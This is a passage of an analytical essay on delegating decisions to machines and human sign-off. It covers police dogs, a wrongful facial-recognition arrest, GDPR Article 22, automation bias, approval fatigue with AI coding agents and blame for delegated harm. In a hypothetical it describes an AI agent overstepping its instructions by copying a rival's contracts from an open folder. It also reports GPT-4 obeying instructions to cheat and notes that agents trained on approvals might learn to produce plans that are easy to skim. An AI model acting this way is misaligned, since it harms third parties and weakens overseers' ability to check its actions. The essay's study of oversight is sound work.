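On this evidence, a program's alert could reasonably justify a car search, as a dog's can, if the program responded to something in that car and had passed blind tests, and if defendants could examine its inputs and errors. The case is much weaker for a program that only infers crime from lawful behaviour. Arrests need separate treatment, because a search quickly shows whether the alert was right and an arrest may not.

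### Angela Lipps

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a series of bank frauds when facial recognition software linked a suspect to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* says the software searches billions of photographs from the internet for likely matches. Its manufacturer described it as "one tool within a broader investigative process" and required trained officers to corroborate its results independently. A match was therefore supposed to be only a lead, with no trigger power.

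North Dakota prosecutors charged Lipps with fraud and theft. On July 14, 2025, US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). A Tennessee jail held her until October, when the authorities moved her to a jail in Fargo, North Dakota.

Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota, and that her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crime. A judge dismissed the charges on December 24, after she had spent 163 days in custody. Vagle writes that Lipps was released into the North Dakota winter in the summer clothes she was arrested in, and needed donations to get as far as Chicago.

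Several people could have stopped the case against Lipps. The investigators could have checked where she had been before asking for charges. Prosecutors could have refused to charge her without evidence independent of the software, and whoever approved the warrant could have asked for the same. After the arrest, prosecutors could have dropped the case as soon as anyone looked at her bank records. Lipps had the evidence that would clear her, but she could not free herself.

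It is unclear how much checking anyone did. Vagle attributes the use of the software to police in West Fargo, a separate force from Fargo's, and reports that the police partly blamed their reliance on a "partner agency" and its AI tools. But Ratanpal writes that Fargo police said they had used the software. If one force ran the search and another acted on it, each may have assumed that the other had confirmed the match.

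Checking the software's match required evidence the software had not used, such as a record of where Lipps was on the day. Comparing the photographs again would not have been enough. The software had picked Lipps out of an enormous collection because she looked like the suspect, so an officer who noticed the resemblance would have learned little. Similarly, a handler's suspicion adds little to a dog's alert if the suspicion helped to cause the alert.

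When Wheetley searched Harris's truck the second time, he soon learned that it held nothing of interest. But jailing Lipps revealed nothing about who had committed the fraud. She could have stayed in jail indefinitely with no sign of a mistake, until somebody examined evidence that had been available from the start.

The police at first denied wrongdoing. In March 2026 Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted errors and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still active. Vagle reports that the department has since changed its AI policies.

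Lipps sued the city and a detective, Lucas Heck, in federal court on September 15. She alleges malicious prosecution and a violation of her civil rights, among other claims, and wants $10 million, according to *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026). The city declined to comment. Fox News' *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026), published on September 28, still described the police's reliance on an uncorroborated match as an allegation. Lipps's lawyer, Dane DeKrey, says the police have never formally stated that she had no part in the fraud.

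## When a person signs off on what a machine has settled

People held every formal power in Angela Lipps's case, so the facial recognition software formally decided nothing about her. Many automated systems work similarly. A machine produces an outcome, which takes effect through a person's approval, or *sign-off*. That person has formal authority over the outcome but may not have decided it.

One way to tell whether the person took part in the decision is to ask whether she would also have signed the opposite answer. Suppose a credit model recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer signs the refusal. If she would have signed an approval just as readily, the model made the decision and she only made it official, but if something in the file would have led her to object to one of the two answers, she took part in deciding. She doesn't have to disagree with the model often, as long as her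 answer depends on something besides the model's.

In Gerry Adams's case, a junior minister signed an order that the Secretary of State had apparently never considered. An empty sign-off is the reverse problem, in which the right person signs without considering the case.

### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a process "quasi-automation" when it is fully automated except for a person who acts as a rubber stamp. He gives three examples.

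In a partly self-driving car, the law typically requires a driver who can take over. Studies that Wagner cites found that drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long in many emergencies. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before. Nobody had programmed it to recognise jaywalkers, so it classified the pedestrian variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. An attentive driver might have braked in time, but only by noticing the danger without the car's help.

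Wagner's second example is software that picks airline passengers for police to search, using booking records and social media. It estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to some group of criminals. Wagner thinks officers would almost never ignore a lead from the software, partly because the police use the searches to test its predictions. He also cites the EU border agency Frontex, which says a guard has 12 seconds on average to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. This evidence is fairly thin, because the 12 seconds are for travellers in general and the claim about leads rests on conversations with people who know the field. Officers also choose how high the probability must be before they search, so they help set the rule even if they have no real say about a particular passenger.

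The third example is Facebook's moderators, who in 2019 often had only a few seconds to judge each picture or post. Software chose which complaints they saw, partly by counting how many users had complained, and more software checked their answers for consistency. Wagner suspects that Facebook employed them partly to suggest that people were in control, but he concedes that they may also have done work that software couldn't yet do. The moderators still settled which pictures and posts stayed up, however hurriedly, so this seems closer to deciding badly than to not deciding.

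### Signs of an empty sign-off

Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. The reviewer is short of time, qualifications, support, or information. She has to adapt to a system that should have been designed around her. She carries heavy legal liability, which suggests she is there to take the blame. She either lacks the authority to change the outcome or rarely uses it.

Fear can also keep reviewers from using their authority to disagree. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that people may avoid overriding a system because they worry about the consequences if it turns out to have been right. If they override it and are wrong, they can't excuse the mistake by saying they followed the machine.

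The briefing's main example of deference is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. It rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool.

A reviewer's high approval rate is, by itself, weak evidence of either care or neglect. Suppose she sees 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. If she rejects only those 20, she approves 98% of the requests. If she approves everything without reading it, her approval rate is 100%.

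Planting known errors and counting how many she catches would be more informative. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call these planted errors "canaries" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They also suggest checking whether reviews take longer for more complicated cases. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge performance.

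A lack of independent information may be the most serious of Wagner's signs, because giving the reviewer more time wouldn't fix it. A loan officer who sees only the score and the model's reasons for it can check whether the reasons fit the score, but not whether the applicant's income is right. The machine's answer influences the reviewer, which is the reverse of cueing in dogs, where a handler's belief can influence the animal.

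### Article 22 and the credit score

In European law, a person's rights can depend on whether a sign-off turns an automated decision into a human one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

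European data protection authorities tried to stop organisations from avoiding the rules on "solely" automated decisions by employing somebody to approve every result. Their guidance, which Wagner quotes, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2022) reviewed the case law and likewise concluded that processing can sometimes count as solely automated despite some human involvement.

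The EU's highest court first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

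The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The EU court closed the gap by treating the score itself as the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. In the case before the court, too low a score almost always led to refusal, according to the legal site datenrecht.ch.

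The ruling fits the test of the opposite answer quite well, because a lender that nearly always follows the score would presumably have lent to OQ if her score had been high. But it also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers use the scores. The same score can count as a decision at one bank and as advice at another, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it. The phrase "draws strongly" is also open to dispute when a lender follows the score in, say, 70% of cases.

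### People whom nobody reviews

A single verdict on a whole process can also be misleading. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), the legal and computing scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examine decisions made in several stages, some automated and some manual. They warn that a process may be fully automated for some people even if others get proper human attention.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software rejects 900 of them, and a manager carefully reads the remaining 100 applications. She decides whom to hire from the 100, and may choose someone the software ranked last among them. But the software alone decided against the other 900, and her careful reading didn't help them. Anybody who watched her work could still conclude that a person made the whole decision.

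Binns and Veale also ask which stage of such a process contains the decision. A law that applied only to the last stage would cover the manager's decision but not the software's. Under the four conditions for delegation, we don't need to choose a single stage. The employer delegated the decision about whom to screen out to the software and kept the decision about whom to hire.

Nobody looks at the rejected applicants again, just as nobody rechecks ground that a mine-detection rat has crossed without scratching. The manager could find some of the mistakes by reading a random sample of the rejected applications. Facebook's moderators were similarly limited because they never saw the complaints that the software held back.

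### The British test

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, guidance on that earlier law from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, says that organisations could make significant decisions by solely automated means only on the grounds of contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this rule. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

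The new definition makes it harder to pass off a rubber stamp as a human decision, but organisations now face fewer restrictions when their decisions count as automated. The Act lets them make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, including a way to contest the result and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A bank might therefore find it simpler to admit that its loan refusals are automated than to pay people to review them all.

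The word "meaningful" also leaves open how long a review should take and how many errors it should catch. Both questions are partly empirical, and the findings so far are discouraging.

### Experiments on human reviewers

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience.

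*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments in which participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, though, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence". They did not find it in a later experiment with civil servants, perhaps because a scandal about discrimination in childcare benefits had just made officials wary.

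Selective adherence is a different problem from rubber-stamping. A reviewer who overrides the machine only when it favours a minority applicant is deciding something, but she is making the results worse, so more overrides are not always better.

Much of the newest evidence concerns AI agents, which often ask users to approve individual actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because, as an agent does more of the work, its user gets less practice at it and loses track of what is going on. Constant requests also lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Developers could make this worse by training agents on users' approvals, because an agent might learn to write plans that are easy to skim and accept. Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own and describe some of the evidence on declining skills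 as preliminary.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic have both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most individual approvals in its coding agent. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approved 97% of requests. By the arithmetic above, that alone proves little. But Anthropic also had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests.

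The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having them review every command as a second line of defence would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells this product and was defending a change to it. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so people might be more careful with their own files. But reports from real users suggest that many are not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved a request that didn't show what the command would do to their files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises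 everything inside the script.

### When review helps

People without a software background did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). All 113 participants supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through 96 of the 238 excessive actions they saw, stopping about 60%. They did at least as well as the automated reviewer that a second group relied on, which stopped about 54%.

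Several differences could explain why these participants outperformed Anthropic's testers. They had only 18 requests, the actions were everyday ones such as spending money or deleting something, and supervising the agent was their only task, while the testers were in the middle of coding. The two experiments also used different kinds of bad action, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

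A third group in Yan's experiment first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group stopped only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the agent asked, they usually said yes, and 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead had a participant's explicit approval. Fewer requests therefore don't guarantee that people will examine the remaining ones more carefully.

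In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a reviewer notice a mistake. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with a coding agent to do the work. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that passed the task's automatic checks. Although the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

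Skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but some of the extra time may have been spent fixing it.

An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that reliable machines are hard to review because their users go longer without a reminder that the machine can be wrong.

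Users may also review an agent's work at points other than individual approval requests. Anthropic reports that people rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of them may have changed their minds, but a user is probably better at judging whether a plan matches what she wants than whether a line of code is safe. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, found that those who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary pay less attention to approval requests. One of these developers may approve a request carelessly and still be supervising the agent.

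### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers often respond to the weaknesses of algorithms by requiring a person to take part. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count more than forty such policies in American government. The usual mistake is to see that an algorithm lacks judgement, add a person who has it, and expect the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this "the MABA-MABA trap", after "men are better at, machines are better at", the lists that engineers have used since 1951 to divide work between people and machines. But a person and a machine working together have problems that neither has alone, and the EDPS quotes the paper's warning that the result can be "the worst of both worlds".

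Suppose a program decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 900 right. Lawmakers add an official who understands unusual cases, hoping she will correct the other 100. She can't tell which claims those are, because the program reports the same confidence for all of them. If she overrides 110 decisions, correcting 50 mistakes and making 60 new ones, the number of correct decisions falls to 890, and the government also has to pay her.

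Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system and to say what the person in it is for. They don't argue for removing the person. They describe nine possible roles, only some of which involve correcting the machine. Others include justifying the outcome, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, and slowing the process down. An official who must wait a day before confirming an eviction may give a tenant time to find a lawyer, even if she never changes an outcome. Her sign-off would be useful only for the delay, and it would be misleading if the government told the tenant that an official had considered the case.

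### Three ways to put a person in the loop

Chiodo and colleagues offer a more formal way to describe what a reviewer can do. They borrow the idea of an *oracle machine* from the theory of computation. This is an imaginary computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. In their version, the oracle is the person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs. They distinguish three set-ups:

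| Set-up | Real queries | Example: planning a car journey | Mathematical equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the process | The program offers one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it | Total function |
| Endpoint action | One, and the person's answer is the output | The program offers several routes, and the driver picks one | Many-one reduction |
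| Involved interaction | More than one, perhaps without limit | The program and driver work out the time, stops and type of route together | Turing reduction |

In the first set-up, the program will produce the same route whatever the driver thinks, unless she stops it. In the second, it leaves only the last step to her. In the third, her answers affect what it does next. The difference between the last two is partly practical. The program could in theory replace twenty yes-or-no questions with one list of every combination of answers, but the list would have 1,048,576 entries.

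Chiodo and colleagues think companies should aim for involved interaction where they can. In such an interaction, each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, and the person can correct it before the end. They think Article 22 generally prohibits trivial monitoring, but that a single choice at the end currently counts as meaningful oversight. In their view, SCHUFA's score was part of an endpoint action that the courts treated as trivial monitoring. The lender was free to choose, but the score nearly always determined its decision.

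"Trivial" is too weak a word for the power to stop, which Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge can be a crucial safety role. The label makes sense for a calculation, where stopping produces no answer. But if an agent is about to delete a company's accounts, the purpose of the review is to let someone stop it, which is the same kind of power as a guide dog's veto.

A person who is asked more questions also doesn't necessarily decide more. A coding agent that asks for permission before every command, and looks for another way when its user refuses, counts as an involved interaction under this definition, because each refusal can change the result. Yet Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands under this arrangement. The three categories describe what a reviewer can change, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn that many small exchanges can hide how little attention she is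 paying.

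## Who answers for a delegated decision

A loan officer who signs a credit model's refusal without reading the file may have decided nothing, but a regulator can still ask her why she signed, and the bank can discipline her if she has no good answer. Nobody can discipline the model, although the bank can change its future behavior by retraining it or switching it off, as police can retrain or retire a dog. A court can't fine or imprison a language model, even if the model writes an apology.

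When one person delegates a decision to another, the first normally stays responsible and the second becomes responsible too. For example, a minister answers to Parliament for what officials decide under the Carltona principle, and the ministry can still discipline the officials. A dog or a program can't answer for a decision delegated to it, so the responsibility has to fall on people who were already involved.

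Sometimes people want to punish somebody but find no suitable target, which the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) give a possible example in *Hiding Behind Machines*. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian, people in Arizona attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

### Giver, operator, designer and institution

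Suppose a hospital's medical director lets a program set the doses of a blood thinner. The program sets a patient's dose far too high, a nurse gives it, and the patient bleeds.

The director delegated dosing to the program. She could have left it to doctors, and she decided which patients the program would cover and who would check it. The case for holding her responsible is weaker if the manufacturer's tests misled her about how often the program went wrong.

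The nurse who operated the program was the last person who could have stopped the dose, and perhaps the only one who saw the patient. But operators can get more blame than their control over the machine justifies. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The driver of the Uber car was partly in this position, because the car's warning came too late to help her. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, connects the moral crumple zone with a wider concern about who should answer for AI.

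The designer probably knows most about how the program fails, and can correct it in every hospital at once. But designers do not always control how customers use their products, as SCHUFA argued about its credit scores.

The hospital gains from any savings, trains the nurse, and can afford to compensate the patient. It will still be there if the director leaves. But when an institution pays, the people who made the mistake may lose nothing.

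*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) places responsibility "unambiguously in human actors and institutions". That rules out the program but leaves the other four. We may not have to choose only one, because the nurse can explain what she saw, the designer can repair the program, and the hospital can pay. Ordinary people seem to divide responsibility in a similar way. In research cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

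### The dog that jumped into a hatchback

All four candidates can try to escape responsibility by saying that the delegate acted on its own. American courts have accepted a version of this argument about police dogs.

In February 1987 an officer in New Mexico stopped John David Stone for speeding and thought he smelled drugs. Stone refused a search and a magistrate denied a warrant, so the officer let him go. A federal drug agent then phoned the police in Albuquerque, who stopped Stone again and sent for a dog. When an officer asked to see the earlier speeding ticket, Stone opened his hatchback to get it. The dog circled the car, showed interest under it and at the passenger door, then jumped into the open hatchback and alerted to a duffel bag, which held about 33,000 tablets of methaqualone, a sedative.

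In *United States v. Stone* (1989), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which includes New Mexico, upheld Stone's conviction. Chief Judge Holloway wrote that the police had enough suspicion to stop the car and have a dog sniff the outside, but did not have probable cause to search inside until the dog alerted there. He called the dog's entry "troubling". But nobody had asked Stone to open the hatchback so that the dog could get in, and the handler had not encouraged it to jump. The handler testified that he dropped the leash and "let him go where his nose would take him". The court held that the dog's "instinctive actions" did not violate the Fourth Amendment.

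In Holloway, the court never said outright that the dog was not acting for the state. Murphy (2025), in *Barking Bad*, a Syracuse Law Review note, finds this assumption implicit in the ruling, because an officer who climbed into the hatchback on the same suspicion would have broken the law. On a narrower reading, the court only examined whether the officers had done anything wrong. But the Tenth Circuit (1998), describing the ruling nine years later, said that the Fourth Amendment "was not implicated", which fits Murphy's reading better.

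The exception has limits. In the 1998 case, officers had opened a van's door and left it open while they waited for a dog, and the handler unleashed the dog as they approached. The court suppressed the drugs. The Ohio Attorney General's *Law Enforcement Bulletin* therefore warns officers not to cue dogs to jump into vehicles, but says there is no violation if a dog enters on its own initiative.

Murphy counts three other federal appeals courts that have clearly adopted the exception, and seven states whose courts follow it or something close to it. The Sixth Circuit applied it again in 2026, in a Kentucky case where a dog had jumped up on a driver's door and put its nose at or slightly through an open window (Wallentine, *When the Dog Jumps*). Idaho's supreme court rejected the exception in 2021 because it makes the case depend on the dog's motives instead of what the officer knew.

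### Whether a trained dog acts on instinct

Murphy argues that a drug dog's search is trained rather than instinctive. Dogs have no natural interest in cocaine, so trainers teach them to associate its smell with a toy and to follow the smell to where it is strongest. If that place is inside a car with an open window, the dog's training gives it a reason to jump in.

She admits that courts use "instinctive" to mean that the handler did not help the dog get in, rather than in its literal sense. Identical jumps can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on what the handler did. This makes her point about animal psychology less important than her point about prediction. A handler who drops the leash next to an open hatchback has a good idea of where the dog may go.

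The exception also gives police little reason to prevent such jumps. Murphy thinks trainers could easily teach a dog to wait for a command before entering any vehicle, but a department that did this would lose evidence it can now use in court. A driver who cannot object to the jump has to challenge the dog's reliability instead, which takes longer and costs more.

A defender of the ruling could reply that courts exclude evidence to discourage police misconduct, and that officers who behaved properly did nothing that needs discouraging. But this reply is inconsistent, because it treats the dog's alert as police evidence and its entry into the car as nobody's act. If the police benefit from either, they should answer for both.

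### An AI agent that exceeds its instructions

Murphy opens with an imaginary drug detector that flies by itself through a driver's open window and beeps. She expects readers to see this as an illegal search, even though the officer only switched it on.

In a 2009 case that Murphy quotes, the Tenth Circuit allowed a dog's entry into a vehicle if the leap was "instinctual rather than orchestrated" and the officers had not asked the driver to open it. The same reasoning would excuse a great deal if we applied it to AI agents. Suppose a company tells an agent to find out what a rival charges, and the agent finds an unprotected online folder and copies the rival's customer contracts. Because the company never mentioned the folder or asked the rival to leave it open, it meets both conditions and could disown the copying while keeping the contracts.

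*Stone* is about criminal evidence and wouldn't decide a dispute between two companies, but it shows the problem with excusing whoever delegates a task from everything they did not order. Under that rule, the company would be safest if it gave the agent a broad goal, set no limits and never asked how the agent reached it. Blame is also easier to avoid with an agent than with a police dog. Police forces usually train or choose their own dogs, while the company probably bought its agent from a developer, so the company can blame the developer's training and the developer can blame the company's instructions.

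It would be fairer to ask whether the company could have foreseen and prevented the copying. If it couldn't, it may deserve no blame, but it still shouldn't keep the contracts. *Stone* treats blame and keeping the benefit as a single question by letting the police use whatever the dog found, as long as they had not encouraged it.

### Whether using a machine reduces the blame

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, its competitor Lufthansa blamed an automated booking system for a jump in ticket prices. In a draft of *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) quote the head of Germany's cartel office, who replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". The researchers ran an experiment to test whether people can avoid blame by delegating decisions to machines.

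At a German university, 149 participants each solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. For some the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. One answer, picked at random, earned money for a third person if it was correct. That person could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 units (€4). The table shows the average change in pay after a wrong answer.

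| Delegate available | Chooser used own answers | Chooser delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| Algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 |

People who delegated to the algorithm therefore did better than people who got it wrong themselves, while delegating to a person made no significant difference. "Punishment" is slightly misleading here, since the average was a reward in every case. The evidence is also fairly weak, because the result for the algorithm was only just significant (p = 0.041), and finding a significant gap for the algorithm but not for the person does not prove that the two gaps differ.

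Participants did not seem to delegate to the algorithm to avoid punishment. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could be due to chance, and those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate. Feier and colleagues warn that others may use machines to avoid punishment once they know that delegating to one attracts less of it.

Results from other experiments differ on who gets blamed. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. But in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, which described a legal decision, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7 as the AI's involvement grew, while ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from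 1.99 to 4.76.

These results may be compatible, because the legal scenarios also told participants that the human had less authority as the AI did more. It is reasonable to blame someone less for a decision she controlled less. It is worrying when a giver keeps full control over whether to delegate and still gets less blame, as in the puzzle experiment.

Blame may also depend on how humanlike the machine seems. Feier and colleagues gave their algorithm no name or voice. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blamed an AI more for wrongdoing if they thought it had a humanlike mind, and warned that AI could become a scapegoat. A company might therefore deflect blame by giving its agent a friendly personality, even though nobody can punish the agent.

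### Rules, examples and goals

Delegating can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a common test of honesty in which participants see ten die rolls and report the numbers. Participants earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others told a machine how to report them.

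| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Specified what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Goals | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The rates were similar in a study of 597 people, where those in the last three groups had to delegate, and in another of 801, where they could choose whether to. The lowest figure may look a little worse than it should, because Köbis and colleagues counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch from "maximize accuracy" as at least partly dishonest. But the main results held when they measured the reported numbers instead.

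Someone who writes a rule to report every 1 as a 6 has to state the lie. With the dial, she can ask for profit and leave the machine to work out that profit requires lying. The handler in Stone's case was in a similar position, since he never told the dog to enter the car. If people could escape responsibility for whatever they did not spell out, many more might give goals instead of rules.

A human delegate can also refuse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes further experiments in which participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for people and for language models. People obeyed 42% of the instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls, although obeying earned them a bonus, while GPT-4 obeyed 93%. In a test about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% for people and 61% for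 GPT-4.

The models in these experiments are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. When people and machines both got written instructions, participants did not clearly ask the machines to cheat more. The difference in the tax test was small, with participants intending machines to declare 83% of their income and people 85%. The larger danger seems to be that a dishonest person who delegates to a machine no longer has a human delegate who might refuse.

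### The case for expert machines

Better results may sometimes justify delegating even when nobody can fully answer for a mistake. In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, Millar and Kerr discuss machines like IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and later advised on cancer treatment. They would call a machine an expert if strong evidence showed that it consistently did a well-defined task better than the average human expert.

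Starting from evidence-based medicine, Millar and Kerr argue that evidence has a "normative pull". A doctor should prescribe the drug that works best in trials, and choosing a worse one because it might work this time is hard to defend. Likewise, evidence that a machine diagnoses better than doctors do would support letting the machine decide.

The difficult cases are urgent ones where a doctor's judgment conflicts with a machine's recommendation and there is no time to compare the reasons for each. The doctor will sometimes be right, but she can't know this beforehand. When she overrides the machine and is right, Millar and Kerr therefore call it moral luck, meaning that she deserves no credit for a choice that merely turned out well.

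Suppose a machine is right nine times out of ten and a doctor seven times out of ten. Each answers the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 340 patients, and the machine would be right on 270 of them. A doctor who always overrode the machine would correct 70 mistakes and make 270 new ones.

This is a strong argument against overriding the machine as a general policy, but it doesn't rule out every override. Suppose the doctor has information that the machine lacks about 50 of those 340 patients, such as an unrecorded allergy, and is right about 40 of them. If she overrides the machine only for those 50, the number of correct answers rises from 900 to 930. The machine's overall record is also compared with that of the average expert, and she may be much better than average.

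Millar and Kerr admit that relying on a track record makes it harder to assign liability. Product liability works well for defective tools, but an expert machine can be wrong about a patient without malfunctioning. They suggest treating the hospital as though a human expert had made the mistake. A court would then normally hear why the expert chose the diagnosis and decide whether she had been careful enough. But a machine's diagnosis may come with no reasons that anyone can follow, so the hospital could only point to the machine's record, the same evidence that justified using it.

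A court could ask whether the hospital had tested the machine on similar patients and acted on earlier mistakes. The court would be judging the decision to delegate instead of the diagnosis. Most of the responsibility would fall on the institution and whoever delegated the decision, and the nurse or doctor would answer only for what she could have noticed.

### What the person judged is owed

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, objects to handing some decisions to a machine even if it is always right. One of her examples is a judge sentencing someone to life in prison. She thinks the judge owes the defendant "recognition respect", the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent. The judge shows it by taking responsibility for the sentence and appreciating what it will do to the defendant's life, and fails to show it by only reading out a program's answer.

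This concern applies even when nothing has gone wrong, unlike the question of whom to blame. Susienka also thinks outsourcing decisions degrades the people who do it. Judges who no longer have to face the consequences of a sentence may stop asking whether the law is just. Citizens who leave public decisions to AI may stop feeling responsible for their society.

She overstates part of her case. She says that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability, but a patient choosing between two drugs has good reason to care that one works for 90% of similar patients. Human officials can also fail to show recognition respect, as when they refuse hundreds of applications from people they never meet. Her objection is therefore partly to bureaucracy in general, and decision-making by machine is only an extreme case of it.

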